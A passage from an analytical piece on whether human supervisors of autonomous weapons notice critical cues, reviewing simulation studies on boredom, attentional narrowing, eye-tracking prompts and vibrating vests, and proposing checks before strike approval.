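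The mission required less than 2 per cent of the participants' time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. They spent about 11 per cent of their time working with the controls, mostly on things that nobody had asked them to do. Video recordings showed that they were not attending to the mission at all for 44 per cent of the session, and that they watched it while doing something else for another 22 per cent. One participant slept for nearly half an hour. The share of time they spent concentrating on the screen fell over the first few hours and then levelled off.

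People who concentrated more tended to do better, but the link was modest and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The best performer concentrated on the screen 75 per cent of the time. But the runner-up spent two hours in a political argument and looked back at his screen about 42 times an hour. That was enough in a simulation where most events could wait. Someone who looks at the screen every minute and a half would probably miss a proposal that expires after 10 seconds, unless an alarm sounded.

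This kind of disengagement can occur without a threat or high arousal. A supervisor who is reading a book will miss both the proposed target, which is the central cue, and the bystander next to it, whereas one whose attention has narrowed would miss only the bystander. An investigator who knew only that the supervisor had missed the bystander could not tell whether he had disengaged or his attention had narrowed.

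Hart also found a hint of something more like narrowing. Participants who were better at destroying hostile targets were slower and less accurate when the command centre asked them to set up a search. Hart concluded that they were so focused on destroying targets that they neglected the searches. The pattern fits a loss of secondary cues, but Hart compared different people rather than the same people with and without stress. Those who did well at destroying targets may have cared less about searches. Still, the result suggests that people can neglect a secondary duty even when they have plenty of time and little to do.

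A real supervisor could suffer from both problems in the same shift. After three quiet hours, he may be reading when an alarm signals that a weapon has found a target. He then has only seconds to work out what is happening, and by the time he is fully alert, he may see little except the target. He might miss a family arriving at the targeted house before the alarm, then overlook them while deciding whether to stop the attack.

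### Remedies that conflict

A bored supervisor needs shorter shifts, regular breaks or more to do, while one whose attention has narrowed under stress needs fewer demands at the moment of decision. Giving each supervisor more weapons to oversee might keep him busy through the quiet hours, but he would have more to watch when several weapons found targets at once.

Extra activity has drawbacks even in quiet periods. In Hart's simulation, people who spent more time working with the controls found and destroyed targets faster. But their vehicles tracked known targets less well, apparently because the changes they made disrupted the software's plans. They also answered questions about the mission less accurately. A supervisor who interferes with a weapon to stay awake could make it work worse.

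Another option is to track the supervisor's gaze and prompt him only when he misses something. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested this on 25 people, most of them students with military training. Each commanded three simulated drones that were protecting a convoy, and twice had to leave the task to do something else. If an eye-tracker showed that they had not looked at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within 3 seconds, the screen displayed a message, changed colour or flashed.

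Each participant did one run with the prompts and one without. Overall, they scored better with the prompts (p = 0.013). Those who started without prompts improved a great deal when they got them, while those who started with prompts did about equally well in both runs. Jei and colleagues think practice contributed to the first group's improvement, and caution that the prompts may not help beginners as much.

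But this pattern could appear even if the prompts helped both groups equally. Suppose practice adds 5 points to the second run and the prompts add 5 points to whichever run has them. People who get the prompts in the second run improve by 10 points. People who get them in the first run gain 5 points from practice but lose the 5 points from the prompts, so their score stays the same.

The score combined the convoy's condition, the time taken and the reporting of late strikes, so it does not show directly whether participants missed fewer cues. The prompts did not reliably change how soon participants made a decision after an interruption. The researchers did not deliberately put anyone under stress, so the result does not show whether a frightened supervisor would notice a flashing box he was not looking for.

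Prompts can also use another sense, such as touch. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people monitored vehicles converging on a self-driving car or an autonomous drone. They used screens, a vest that vibrated to show where each hazard was, or both. They found the drone harder to monitor, partly because hazards could come from above and below. With the vest, they rated their situational awareness higher than with screens alone and did not report a reliably higher workload.

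Participants rated their awareness higher with only the vest and the screens switched off than when they could see the scene. The vest may have given them a simpler picture in which they felt more confident. Self-ratings, like the crews' own accounts of strikes, are a poor measure of cue loss. Participants also had unlimited time to respond, so the experiment does not show whether the vest would help under a deadline.

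Both aids can draw attention only to things the software has already recognised as important, a limitation that matters more for autonomous weapons than for convoys or cars. If the software has misclassified a family car as a military vehicle, it is unlikely to flash a warning about the children beside it. Better prompts might keep a supervisor watching the target while the evidence that should stop the attack stays at the edge of their attention.

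Checks that would help a crew notice such a cue could also help a supervisor. Before approving an attack, the supervisor could be required to mark the people visible near the target and state how old the image is. Alternatively, a second person could argue against the strike, as Said proposed after Kabul. Either check would take time, so it would work only if the weapon could wait for the supervisor's decision.
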